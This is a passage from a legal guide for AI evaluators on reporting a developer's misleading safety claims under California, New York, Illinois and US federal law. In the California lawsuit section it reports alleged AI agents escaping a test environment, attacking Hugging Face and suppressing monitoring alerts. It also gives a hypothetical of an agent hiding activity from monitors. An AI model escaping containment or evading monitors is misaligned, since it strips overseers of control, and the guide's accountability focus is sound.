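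"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control. The law would probably cover a false claim that tests found the model gave no help with nerve agents, but it usually wouldn't cover a false figure for how often a model makes things up.

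The break-in example, in which the developer reported a 30% success rate as "below 10%", is harder to classify. To show that the developer made a false statement about catastrophic risk, the evaluator would have to connect those break-ins to an attack that could cause more than $1 billion in damage. The ban on false statements about the framework may be easier to use. If the framework requires extra safeguards once a model succeeds in 20% of attempts, and the developer did not add them but claims to have followed the framework, the evaluator can argue that the claim is false.

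A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but careless statement can therefore still break the law, and the evaluator doesn't need proof that the developer intended to deceive. A dated email showing that the developer had the full count before publication would weaken both parts of the defence.

SB 53 also requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the "extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer may do this in a system card. If the card describes an inconclusive five-day test of safeguards against biological weapons as expert confirmation that the safeguards work, the evaluator could argue that the developer misdescribed something the law required it to summarise.

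If the developer redacts one of these documents, it must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could therefore ask for that information long after the evaluator's access has ended.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so it is unclear what a smaller company would face for a false statement.

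### The Midas Project's allegation and California's lawsuit

Outsiders can allege a breach of California's SB 53 using only public documents. The Midas Project did so in its dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex and the ambiguous wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and that duty has no exception for good faith. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI could be liable even if it sincerely read it differently, although a court might resolve the ambiguity in the company's favour. The law does have a good-faith exception, but it would help OpenAI only against a separate charge of making a false statement. The attorney general does not appear to have announced any action over the allegation.

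California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment, even though it assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

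Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites, as part of his evidence, OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack. The case has only just begun, so it does not yet show what a court would count as a misleading safety claim.

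California's unfair competition law covers deceptive business practices in general, including those unrelated to catastrophic risk. An evaluator who complains to the attorney general about a misleading system card could cite both laws.

### Where an outsider can report in California

SB 53 creates no special channel for outsiders who suspect a false statement. They can write to the attorney general or call the office's whistleblower hotline. The Assembly committee says that the hotline takes calls from people with information about possible violations of state or federal law, and that the office must keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review.

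Reports from the employees whom SB 53 protects are exempt from California's public records law. That exemption doesn't cover an outsider's complaint about a false statement, but other exemptions, such as the one for investigation files, may keep the complaint private.

The law does give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, which it defines as:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights;
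- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke this.

Reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services. They must give the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

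A false statement in a system card can conceal a critical safety incident, though it is not one itself. For example, an embedded evaluator might learn that an AI agent deliberately hid dangerous activity from the company's monitors during ordinary work, and then read in the system card that no model had done this. The evaluator could report the agent's behaviour to the Office of Emergency Services and the false statement to the attorney general. The developer must also report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

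From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general on the reports received from protected employees. Neither has to count outsiders' complaints about false statements.

### Who SB 53 protects

SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators. Its whistleblower rules apply to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent the report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists, and can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

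If an employee sues over a dismissal, for example, and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The developer must send the reporter monthly updates and share reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. SB 53 gives evaluators no right to use this channel, but a developer can open it to outsiders, as Anthropic apparently has. A covered employee can also help an evaluator by using the channel to tell directors anonymously that the company ignored the evaluator's correction request.

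Other employees can rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report suspected legal violations to the government. In *McVeigh v Recology San Francisco* (2013), a state appeals court held that the section also covers reports about violations by third parties. An evaluation organisation in California therefore should not dismiss an employee for telling the attorney general that a developer broke SB 53. But the section would not normally stop the developer from suing that employee or ending its contract with the organisation.

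A freelance tester whom the developer pays directly may also be able to argue that they are an employee. Under the Labor Code, a paid worker is presumed to be an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. Testing models is arguably part of an AI developer's usual business. The history of SB 53 weakens this argument, because the bill originally protected contractors and legislators removed that protection. The Assembly committee lists that change among several made "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030.

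Legislators had already received advice on whether whistleblower protection should extend beyond employees to people such as contractors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggested that broader coverage could strengthen accountability. Covering evaluators could do this, for example, because they may hold the records that contradict a system card.

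### Auditors under SB 813 and AB 1405

California adopted two laws on outside auditors in September 2026. Neither requires an auditor to tell the state that a developer has misreported its results or protects one who does.

SB 813 creates an official designation, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify. Developers don't have to use a designated organisation. Each designated organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes to its governance and funding, but the report need not include what it found at any developer.

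The agency must also set procedures for suspending an auditor's designation, and these must take account of material misrepresentations in audit reports. An auditor that knowingly repeated a developer's false figure could therefore have its designation suspended.

SB 813 gives developers a reason to want a favourable audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, the court can consider that an audit took place under a recognised standard, although this does not settle the case. An auditor that discovers it was misled should correct its report quickly, because the developer might later rely on the audit in court.

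AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of whether an AI system's internal controls meet state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the auditor to give the audited company a report covering:

- the results and the documents that support them;
- any deficiencies and, where appropriate, how to fix them;
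- whether the company followed its internal safety standards;
- what the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in its evidence or access.

The law doesn't require the auditor to publish this report or send it to the state. In the break-in example, an auditor could satisfy AB 1405 by telling the developer that the run logs show a 30% success rate, which the developer already knows. But the auditor must keep its supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could still find them. Earlier versions of the bill restricted when auditors could disclose confidential information. The final text has no such rule, so disclosure depends on the contract and other laws.

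AB 1405 creates a reporting channel that covers only misconduct by auditors. An auditor may not stop an employee from using that channel or going to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punish the employee for doing so, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the auditor broke the act's rules.

That protection could occasionally expose a developer's misreporting. Suppose a developer refuses to hand over its run logs, and a manager at the audit firm deletes any mention of the refusal from the report to keep the client happy. An employee could report the firm for omitting an important gap in the evidence, and the state would also learn about the withheld logs. If the firm's report were honest, the employee would have nothing to report under AB 1405, even if the developer later misquoted the report.

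### What the governor's expert group recommended

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published recommendations for stronger laws, after consulting four outside experts the governor had convened. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) gives the most prominence to mandatory independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Two other recommendations would do more to help someone who suspects misreporting.

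CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a proposal to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This would restore the protection for contractors that legislators removed in 2025. A self-employed tester with a contract would benefit most. Employees of an evaluation organisation, which holds the contract itself, and peer reviewers, who have no contract, might not benefit, depending on how legislators defined a contractor.

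The other would require auditors to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A regulator would then receive the 30% figure as part of the audit, so the auditor would not have to accuse anyone or rely on whistleblower protection. The state would also license auditors and could revoke the licences of those without enough independence or expertise.

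The expert group's proposals are not binding. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that legislators can introduce bills from 7 December and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January.

### New York's RAISE Act and confidential portal

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, large developers will have to publicly disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents, and the state's attorney general can sue those that don't. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said the attorney general could also sue over false statements. The maximum penalty would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

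New York's attorney general, Letitia James, began asking for information before the act took effect. In 2026 she urged workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. The law firm expects contractors and others with inside knowledge to respond too.

Until January, a complaint has to rely on other laws. James's office named the state's SHIELD Act, which covers the security of personal data, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. Neither fits a false test result well. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which gives James a general power to act against repeated fraud or illegality in business, is more promising because a misleading system card can affect many customers.

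New York also protects individual contractors better than California does. Section 740 of its Labor Law bans retaliation against employees, former employees and self-employed contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A freelancer who tests models for a developer in New York could qualify if they don't employ anyone else. The law doesn't cover evaluation organisations, because it protects only individuals.

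Before going to the authorities, the reporter must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the company about the problem and give it a reasonable chance to correct it. A dated correction request like the one described earlier would be good evidence of that effort. The reporter can skip notifying the company if there is an imminent and serious danger to the public, or if they reasonably believe the company would destroy evidence. The section may be little help to a tester who works entirely in California, where most of the largest developers have their headquarters.

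### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has adopted the kind of audit requirement that California dropped from SB 53. Under SB 315, large developers must have an independent auditor check their compliance with the act every year from 2028. A developer unhappy with its auditor may still be able to choose a more agreeable firm the following year.

A compliance audit may not cover every safety claim. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran the tests it had promised without comparing each figure in the system card with the run logs. An auditor that notices a discrepancy should ask for the records and describe the problem in its report, even if it is unclear whether the audit covers that figure. Before accepting the work, the auditor should also make sure the contract lets it report a suspected false statement directly to the state.

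Other outsiders can complain to the Illinois attorney general, who can sue companies for deceptive practices under the state's consumer fraud law. The state's general Whistleblower Act protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to the government. An outside evaluator would need legal advice on whether the act protects them against a developer that does not employ them.

| State | Recipient | Who may report | What is unlawful | Who is protected | Start date |
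|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney general, or the Office of Emergency Services for critical safety incidents | Anyone | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, also breaking their own safety framework or making false statements about following it | The developer's employees, with the strongest protection for those who handle serious risks. Outside evaluators have none under SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
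| New York | Attorney general, through a confidential portal | Workers and others with inside knowledge | Repeated business fraud. Under the RAISE Act, failing to disclose safety measures or report incidents, and making false statements | Employees, former employees and self-employed contractors | Portal open in 2026, RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Attorney general | Anyone | Deceptive business practices. Under SB 315, failing to have an annual independent audit | Employees, under the general Whistleblower Act | Audits from 2028 |

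### How federal law could override the state laws

Congress could remove many of these duties by passing a law that pre-empts, or overrides, state rules. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill that would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin, who opposes the draft, thinks it would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the pre-emption clause, and has indicated that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate shutdown mechanisms.

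If the original version became law, Illinois would probably lose its mandatory audits, and California and New York would probably lose their incident reports. The effect on SB 53's ban on false statements is less certain, because the ban does not require a developer to publish anything. Even if the ban survived, a cautious developer with no duty to publish test results could say less about safety, which would leave outsiders fewer statements to check.

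State laws that apply to every kind of business are more likely to survive federal pre-emption than laws specific to AI. These general laws include California's unfair competition law, New York's power to act against repeated fraud and the states' general whistleblower laws. An evaluator who files a complaint under SB 53 or the RAISE Act can prepare for pre-emption by also citing one of them.

Federal rules could also coexist with state ones. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own, if the federal rules are at least as strict. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rules would still violate the state law. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes the Frontier Act, a bill that would write testing requirements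 into federal law. The bill's effect on complaints to the states would depend on whether Congress also barred states from enforcing their own rules.

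## United States federal law: who can receive a report and who is protected

No federal law specifically bans misleading system cards, and none protects everyone who reports one. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, while the laws for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these laws did not help them, because many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

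A reporter therefore has to show that the misreporting broke a law written for another purpose. In the break-in example, reporting a 30% success rate as "below 10%" could be securities fraud if it misled investors, a deceptive practice if it misled customers, or part of a false claim if a federal agency paid for the model because of it. A separate law lets people show trade secrets to officials when they report a suspected violation.

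| Law | What the report should show | Recipient | Protection for an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities laws | The developer misled investors about something important. | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Mostly against the evaluator's own employer |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The developer misled customers about something that affects their choices. | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | None |
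| False Claims Act | The developer used a knowingly false statement to get federal money. | A federal court and the Justice Department | Covers contractors and agents as well as employees |
| Trade-secret immunity | Someone may have broken a law. | A US official or a lawyer, in confidence | Against trade-secret claims only |

### Misleading investors

A company commits securities fraud if it knowingly or recklessly misleads investors about something important in connection with buying or selling its shares. The misleading statement doesn't have to appear in a financial document, so a system card could count if investors would reasonably rely on it.

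Importance may be the hardest part to show. Many investors would not care how often a model broke into a simulated network, but would care more if a 30% success rate meant the developer had to delay the model's release under its own safety framework.

These rules also apply to private companies. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a privately held blood-testing company, with misleading investors about what its machines could do. An evaluator can therefore report OpenAI to the SEC now, even though, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026), the company does not plan to go public until next year.

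WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic must now file regular reports with the SEC, and its financial auditors must follow the section 10A procedure described earlier. The listing also brings Anthropic under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud against a public company's shareholders. The act already applied to Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

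The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document it gave investors before the sale, that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight. A general warning like this would not excuse a false statement about a completed test.

Anyone can send the SEC a tip. If the tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the reporter may receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Only individuals can receive these awards, so an evaluation organisation cannot claim one.

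The SEC has already settled cases against two investment advisers over exaggerated claims to use AI, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Those cases concerned whether the firms used the technology they advertised, which is easier to check than a safety result.

### Who is protected when reporting to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans employers from punishing people who report securities violations to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this protection applies only to people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president, had told only senior management about his suspicions before the company dismissed him, so he could not sue under Dodd-Frank. An evaluator's employee who wants this protection would need to report to the SEC before, or at the same time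 as, raising the matter internally.

Sarbanes-Oxley also protects reports to a supervisor, another federal agency or Congress. The employee normally has only 180 days after the retaliation to complain to the Labor Department. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the act covers employees of a public company's private contractors. The two plaintiffs worked for private firms that advised or managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies with no employees, so a narrower reading would have protected almost nobody in the mutual fund industry.

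Under *Lawson*, an employee of an evaluation organisation that works for Anthropic could probably sue the organisation if it dismissed her for reporting that Anthropic had misled its shareholders. It is less clear that she could sue Anthropic for demanding her removal, because the employees in *Lawson* sued their own employers.

The organisation may not count as a contractor either. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), which proposes amendments to the bill of the same name, notes that evaluators often test models under a partnership with the developer rather than a paid contract.

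SEC Rule 21F-17 bans anyone from impeding an individual who wants to contact SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The individual doesn't have to be an employee. In 2024, J.P. Morgan's securities business paid an $18 million penalty over agreements with its clients.

Under this rule, a developer should not require an evaluator to get permission before contacting the SEC. The SEC can penalise a company for imposing this requirement even if nobody has tried to report anything. This matters because, as Sayidali and colleagues note, the US Government Accountability Office found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable. But the rule covers only communication with the SEC, and an evaluator can't use it to sue the developer.

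Financial auditors usually cannot collect an SEC award for information they learned during an audit required by the securities laws. People at firms hired for compliance work or to investigate possible lawbreaking are also generally excluded. One exception may apply if they report to a suitable senior person and then wait 120 days before going to the SEC.

These limits probably do not apply to an evaluator that only measures a model's hacking ability, but they may apply to a firm that checks whether a developer follows its safety framework. The limits affect only the award, so someone who cannot receive one may still be protected from retaliation.

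### Deceiving consumers

The FTC can act against a company for a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, and it doesn't have to prove intent. Customers can be businesses, so a bank that chose a model because of its safety results could be one of the customers deceived.

In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. The company agreed to stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support. As in the break-in example, an outside test contradicted a figure the company had published, but Workado was advertising its product's main function. As under UK consumer law, a figure that appears only in a system card makes a weaker case than one the developer also used in its advertising.

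Anyone can complain to the FTC, including peer reviewers and academics with no connection to the developer. But the FTC has no award programme for these complaints, and the FTC Act does not protect the people who make them. The agency also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It typically gets an order against further deception and can seek penalties if the company violates that order.

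Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an FTC official confirmed an inquiry into the two companies and other AI developers. The inquiry may make FTC staff more familiar with the companies' safety claims by the time a complaint arrives, but it doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

### False claims to a government buyer

Under the False Claims Act, a company is liable if it knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or a false statement that is important to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

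Duke University's 2019 settlement shows how false data can become part of a claim for money. According to the allegations, a research technician falsified or invented data, including measurements of lung function in mice. Duke used false data in applications and progress reports for grants, which the National Institutes of Health and the Environmental Protection Agency paid.

The False Claims Act case against Duke depended on the use of the data to get and keep grants. Publishing the data in a journal would not by itself have broken the act. Duke agreed to pay $112.5 million to settle allegations covering 30 grants. Joseph Thomas, a former Duke employee who brought the lawsuit, received $33.75 million, or 30%, which is the highest share the act allows.

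A false figure in a system card needs a similar connection to federal money. Suppose the developer in the break-in example offers its model to a federal agency, includes the "below 10%" figure in its bid and then sends invoices. The evaluator might have a case if knowing the true figure of 30% would have led the agency to refuse the model or pay less. If the agency knew the true figure and kept paying, the developer could argue that the difference did not matter.

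The evaluator doesn't have to work for the developer, and an organisation can sue as well as an individual. The procedure works as follows:

1. The evaluator's lawyer files the lawsuit under seal, which keeps it secret from the public and the developer, and gives the Justice Department the evidence.
2. The department has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. It often gets extensions, which can last for years.
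3. If the department takes over and wins or settles, the evaluator usually receives 15% to 25% of the money. If the evaluator has to continue alone and succeeds, the share is 25% to 30%.

An evaluator who reveals the lawsuit while it is under seal could face sanctions, which makes this route awkward for one who wants to warn the public. Publishing the evidence before suing is also risky, because a court may dismiss a lawsuit based on publicly disclosed information unless the person who brought it counts as an original source. An evaluator considering both should get legal advice before publishing.

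In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that private lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional, contrary to several earlier appeals court decisions. Anyone planning to sue should check whether higher courts have since settled the question.

The False Claims Act protects employees, contractors and agents from retaliation for trying to stop a false claim. A freelance tester therefore has a better chance of suing the developer under it than under the securities laws. But the act refers to the "terms and conditions of employment", so a court might refuse to apply it to an independent organisation that loses a testing agreement.

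Another federal law, described by Gitau and colleagues, protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. It may cover an evaluator's employee if the evaluator does part of the work on a developer's federal contract. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would extend protection to reprisals ordered by a federal employee (Congressional Record, 2026).

### Giving trade secrets to officials

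Run logs and unpublished test methods may be a developer's trade secrets. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code gives individuals immunity from trade-secret claims for disclosing such information to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer. They must disclose it in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit.

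In the break-in example, the evaluator's employee could give the run logs to the SEC, the FTC or California's attorney general. The section does not mention foreign officials, so relying on it to send the same logs to the EU's AI Office would be risky. It also does not cover disclosures to journalists.

The immunity has other limits. It protects an "individual", which may exclude an evaluation organisation that reports in its own name. It covers liability under trade-secret law but does not mention breach of contract. It also does not excuse someone who obtained the information by breaking into a system.

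Even a person who qualifies for immunity may have to prove that in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge refused to dismiss the company's claim at the outset because the court did not yet have enough facts to decide whether the immunity applied. An evaluator should therefore keep a record of what it disclosed, to whom and why.

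### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would create the first federal whistleblower protection specifically for people working on AI. It covers reports about:

- violations of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security;
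- security weaknesses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI.

Under the bill, a person making a report would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. They could tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, their supervisor or someone else at their employer with the power to act. Disclosures to the press would not be protected.

Misreporting would not automatically qualify under the bill. In the break-in example, the report would have to concern a violation such as securities fraud, or a danger that the developer had failed to address. A breach of California's SB 53 would not be enough by itself, because the bill covers only violations of federal law. Gitau and colleagues want to add violations of state AI laws. They also want to remove the words about failing to respond appropriately, because a company could cite even a superficial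 response as a defence.

Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. Remedies would include getting the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. Contracts could not waive these rights or force the reporter into private arbitration. Legal 500 notes that the bill offers no financial award for reporting.

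The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, so it would cover a freelancer paid to test a model. It almost certainly would not cover an evaluator with no contract or payment, because it restricts only an "employer", which it defines as someone who pays a covered individual for work. An academic who tests a public model and then loses access to it has no such employer.

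The bill would only partly cover employees of evaluation organisations. It would stop an organisation from dismissing an employee for reporting a developer's violation to a regulator, but Gitau and colleagues conclude that, on a plain reading, it would not protect the employee against the developer. They propose covering any person or organisation that has access to a non-public AI system or related safety information under a written agreement. This would cover unpaid embedded evaluators, but probably not academics who test public models without an agreement.

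Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that a single senator can block. On 5 November Legal 500 still described the bill as pending. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

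*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that another bill, the Frontier Act, would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews. If Congress passed both bills, whistleblowers could also report failures to meet these duties, which would be violations of federal law that the whistleblower act covers.

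### Lawsuits and lost work

Even an evaluator who reports to the right authority may have to defend a lawsuit. A developer that sues for defamation must show that the evaluator made a false statement of fact that damaged its reputation. A well-known developer would probably also have to prove that the evaluator knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That is hard to prove, but even so, a small organisation may struggle to pay to defend itself.

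A report that gives the figures without accusing anyone of lying, like the earlier correction request, carries less risk. Many states give some legal protection to complaints made to authorities. California and New York also let courts dismiss weak lawsuits over speech on public issues at an early stage and order the company to pay the defendant's legal costs.

A true report can still breach a confidentiality agreement. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against people who report wrongdoing, but they are less sympathetic to people who take far more than they need. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee preparing a False Claims Act case copied almost 11 gigabytes of company data, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. An evaluator in the break-in example should copy only the records about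 the 50 runs, and only if its contract and the law allow it.

Developers can also bring claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is entitled to obtain information does not exceed authorised access by obtaining it for an improper purpose. An embedded evaluator who opens run logs covered by their account's permissions should therefore be fairly safe under the act, even if they plan to report what they find. Opening files that are off limits, or logging in after the developer has ended their access, would be much riskier.

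Federal law also does little to protect evaluators from losing future work, and this is hard to prevent by contract too. Sayidali and colleagues point out that developers can withdraw access through their terms of service or by suspending an account, and an evaluator would struggle to prove why a developer never offered it another contract.

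## Choosing between an anonymous, a confidential and a public report

An evaluator who fears a lawsuit or the loss of future work may want to keep their name off a report. They can choose between four kinds:

- In an **anonymous** report, the recipient doesn't know who the reporter is.
- In a **confidential** report, the recipient knows the name but withholds it from the developer and the public.
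- In a **named** report, the recipient may tell the developer who complained.
- A **public** report is open to everyone. It usually carries a name, although someone can also publish without one or speak to a journalist who withholds it.

| Type | Credibility | Follow-up questions | Legal cover | Risk of identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Depends entirely on the evidence | Possible only if the reporter keeps checking for messages or uses a go-between | Retaliation is harder to prove | Low if the evidence is public, high if few people had it |
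| Confidential | The recipient can check the reporter's job and access | Easy | Usually good if the recipient is an authority that the law names | The contents may still identify the reporter, and a court may order disclosure |
| Named | The developer can't dismiss the source as unknown | Easy, and the developer can ask too | The same laws apply, and it is easier to prove that the developer knew who reported | Certain |
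| Public | Anyone can examine the claim | Anyone can ask, including journalists | Often the weakest, unless the contract allows publication | Certain if signed |

A name adds little credibility when the evidence is a document that the recipient can check. In the break-in example, an official who receives the evaluator's final report, with its 15 successes in 50 runs, can ask for the developer's copy. A name matters more when the evidence is someone's memory of a conversation, because the official needs to know whether that person was present.

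Real cases don't show which kind of report works better. A collection from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) covers 6 named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies. According to the collection, one insider's testimony shaped the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. But a law is much easier to trace to someone who testified than to an anonymous source, so the collection may understate what anonymous reports achieve.

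Anonymity can also weaken a reporter's legal position. Someone who sues over retaliation normally has to show that the developer knew or suspected that they made the report, which is difficult if they hid their identity. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report anonymously and are later identified, but each member state decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. In the United States, the SEC accepts anonymous tips but pays an award for one only if a lawyer represents the reporter.

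### Why an encrypted inbox may not hide the reporter

Suppose the developer in the break-in example gave three outside organisations the same checkpoint. Only one ran the break-in test, and four of its employees saw the result. One of the four sends the final report without her name to an encrypted inbox, such as the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

The anonymous inbox works as intended, and the official who opens the report doesn't know who sent it. The official then asks the developer why its system card contradicts the outside test. The developer knows which organisation ran that test and probably knows who worked on it, so it can narrow the outside suspects to four people.

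The developer would put the reporter's chance of being the source at one in four only if it had no other clues. Suppose she had objected to the reclassified results on a call, and the developer thinks this makes her five times as likely to be the source as each of her three colleagues. Its estimate for her rises to 5 ÷ (5 + 1 + 1 + 1), or about 63%. The developer doesn't need proof to leave her off the next project. Her colleagues may lose work too, although they reported nothing.

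Some of the developer's own staff also saw the result, so the company would have more people to suspect. But the company can search their work email and check which accounts opened the file. It can do the same with an embedded evaluator who uses company equipment.

AIWI advises people to use a private device and a public network they don't regularly use, and to disguise their writing style with a language model that runs on their own computer. These precautions make a message harder to trace, but the reporter could still be identified if few people knew about the 15 successes.

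Anonymity works much better for someone who finds a contradiction between two public documents than for an evaluator with rare access, because anyone could have noticed the contradiction. Evaluators with rare access are often the easiest to identify, even though they often have the best evidence.

### What makes identification harder

An evaluation organisation can protect its staff by circulating results more widely. If 20 employees routinely receive every final result, the probability that the woman who objected is the source falls to 5 ÷ (5 + 19), or about 21%. The contract has to allow this, and the practice has to start before any dispute, because emailing an old result to 16 more people the week before a complaint would only attract attention.

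The reporter should also leave out details that fewer people know than the result itself. Including a remark from a call that only two outside evaluators joined would cut the number of outside suspects from four to two, even if 20 people had seen the result.

If the organisation makes the report, there is no individual complainant to identify. But the developer can still end the organisation's contract, and an organisation may have less legal protection than a person. A director who signs the report in their own name can draw attention away from the employee who ran the test, but takes on the risk.

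A lawyer can pass on the report and answer follow-up questions without revealing the client's name. This doesn't solve the one-in-four problem either, because the developer can still recognise the evidence. The lawyer can help more by asking the authority to make a broad request. If the authority demands the records of every external test mentioned in the system card, the developer can't easily tell which result prompted the request or whether anyone complained.

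If the reporter will be easy to identify whatever they do, a confidential report to an authority is usually better than an anonymous one. The official can ask questions, and the reporter has a dated record to use if the developer retaliates. The reporter should first ask when the authority might have to reveal their name. Under the Whistleblower Directive, for example, an authority may reveal it when the law requires this for an investigation or court case, and must normally warn the reporter first.

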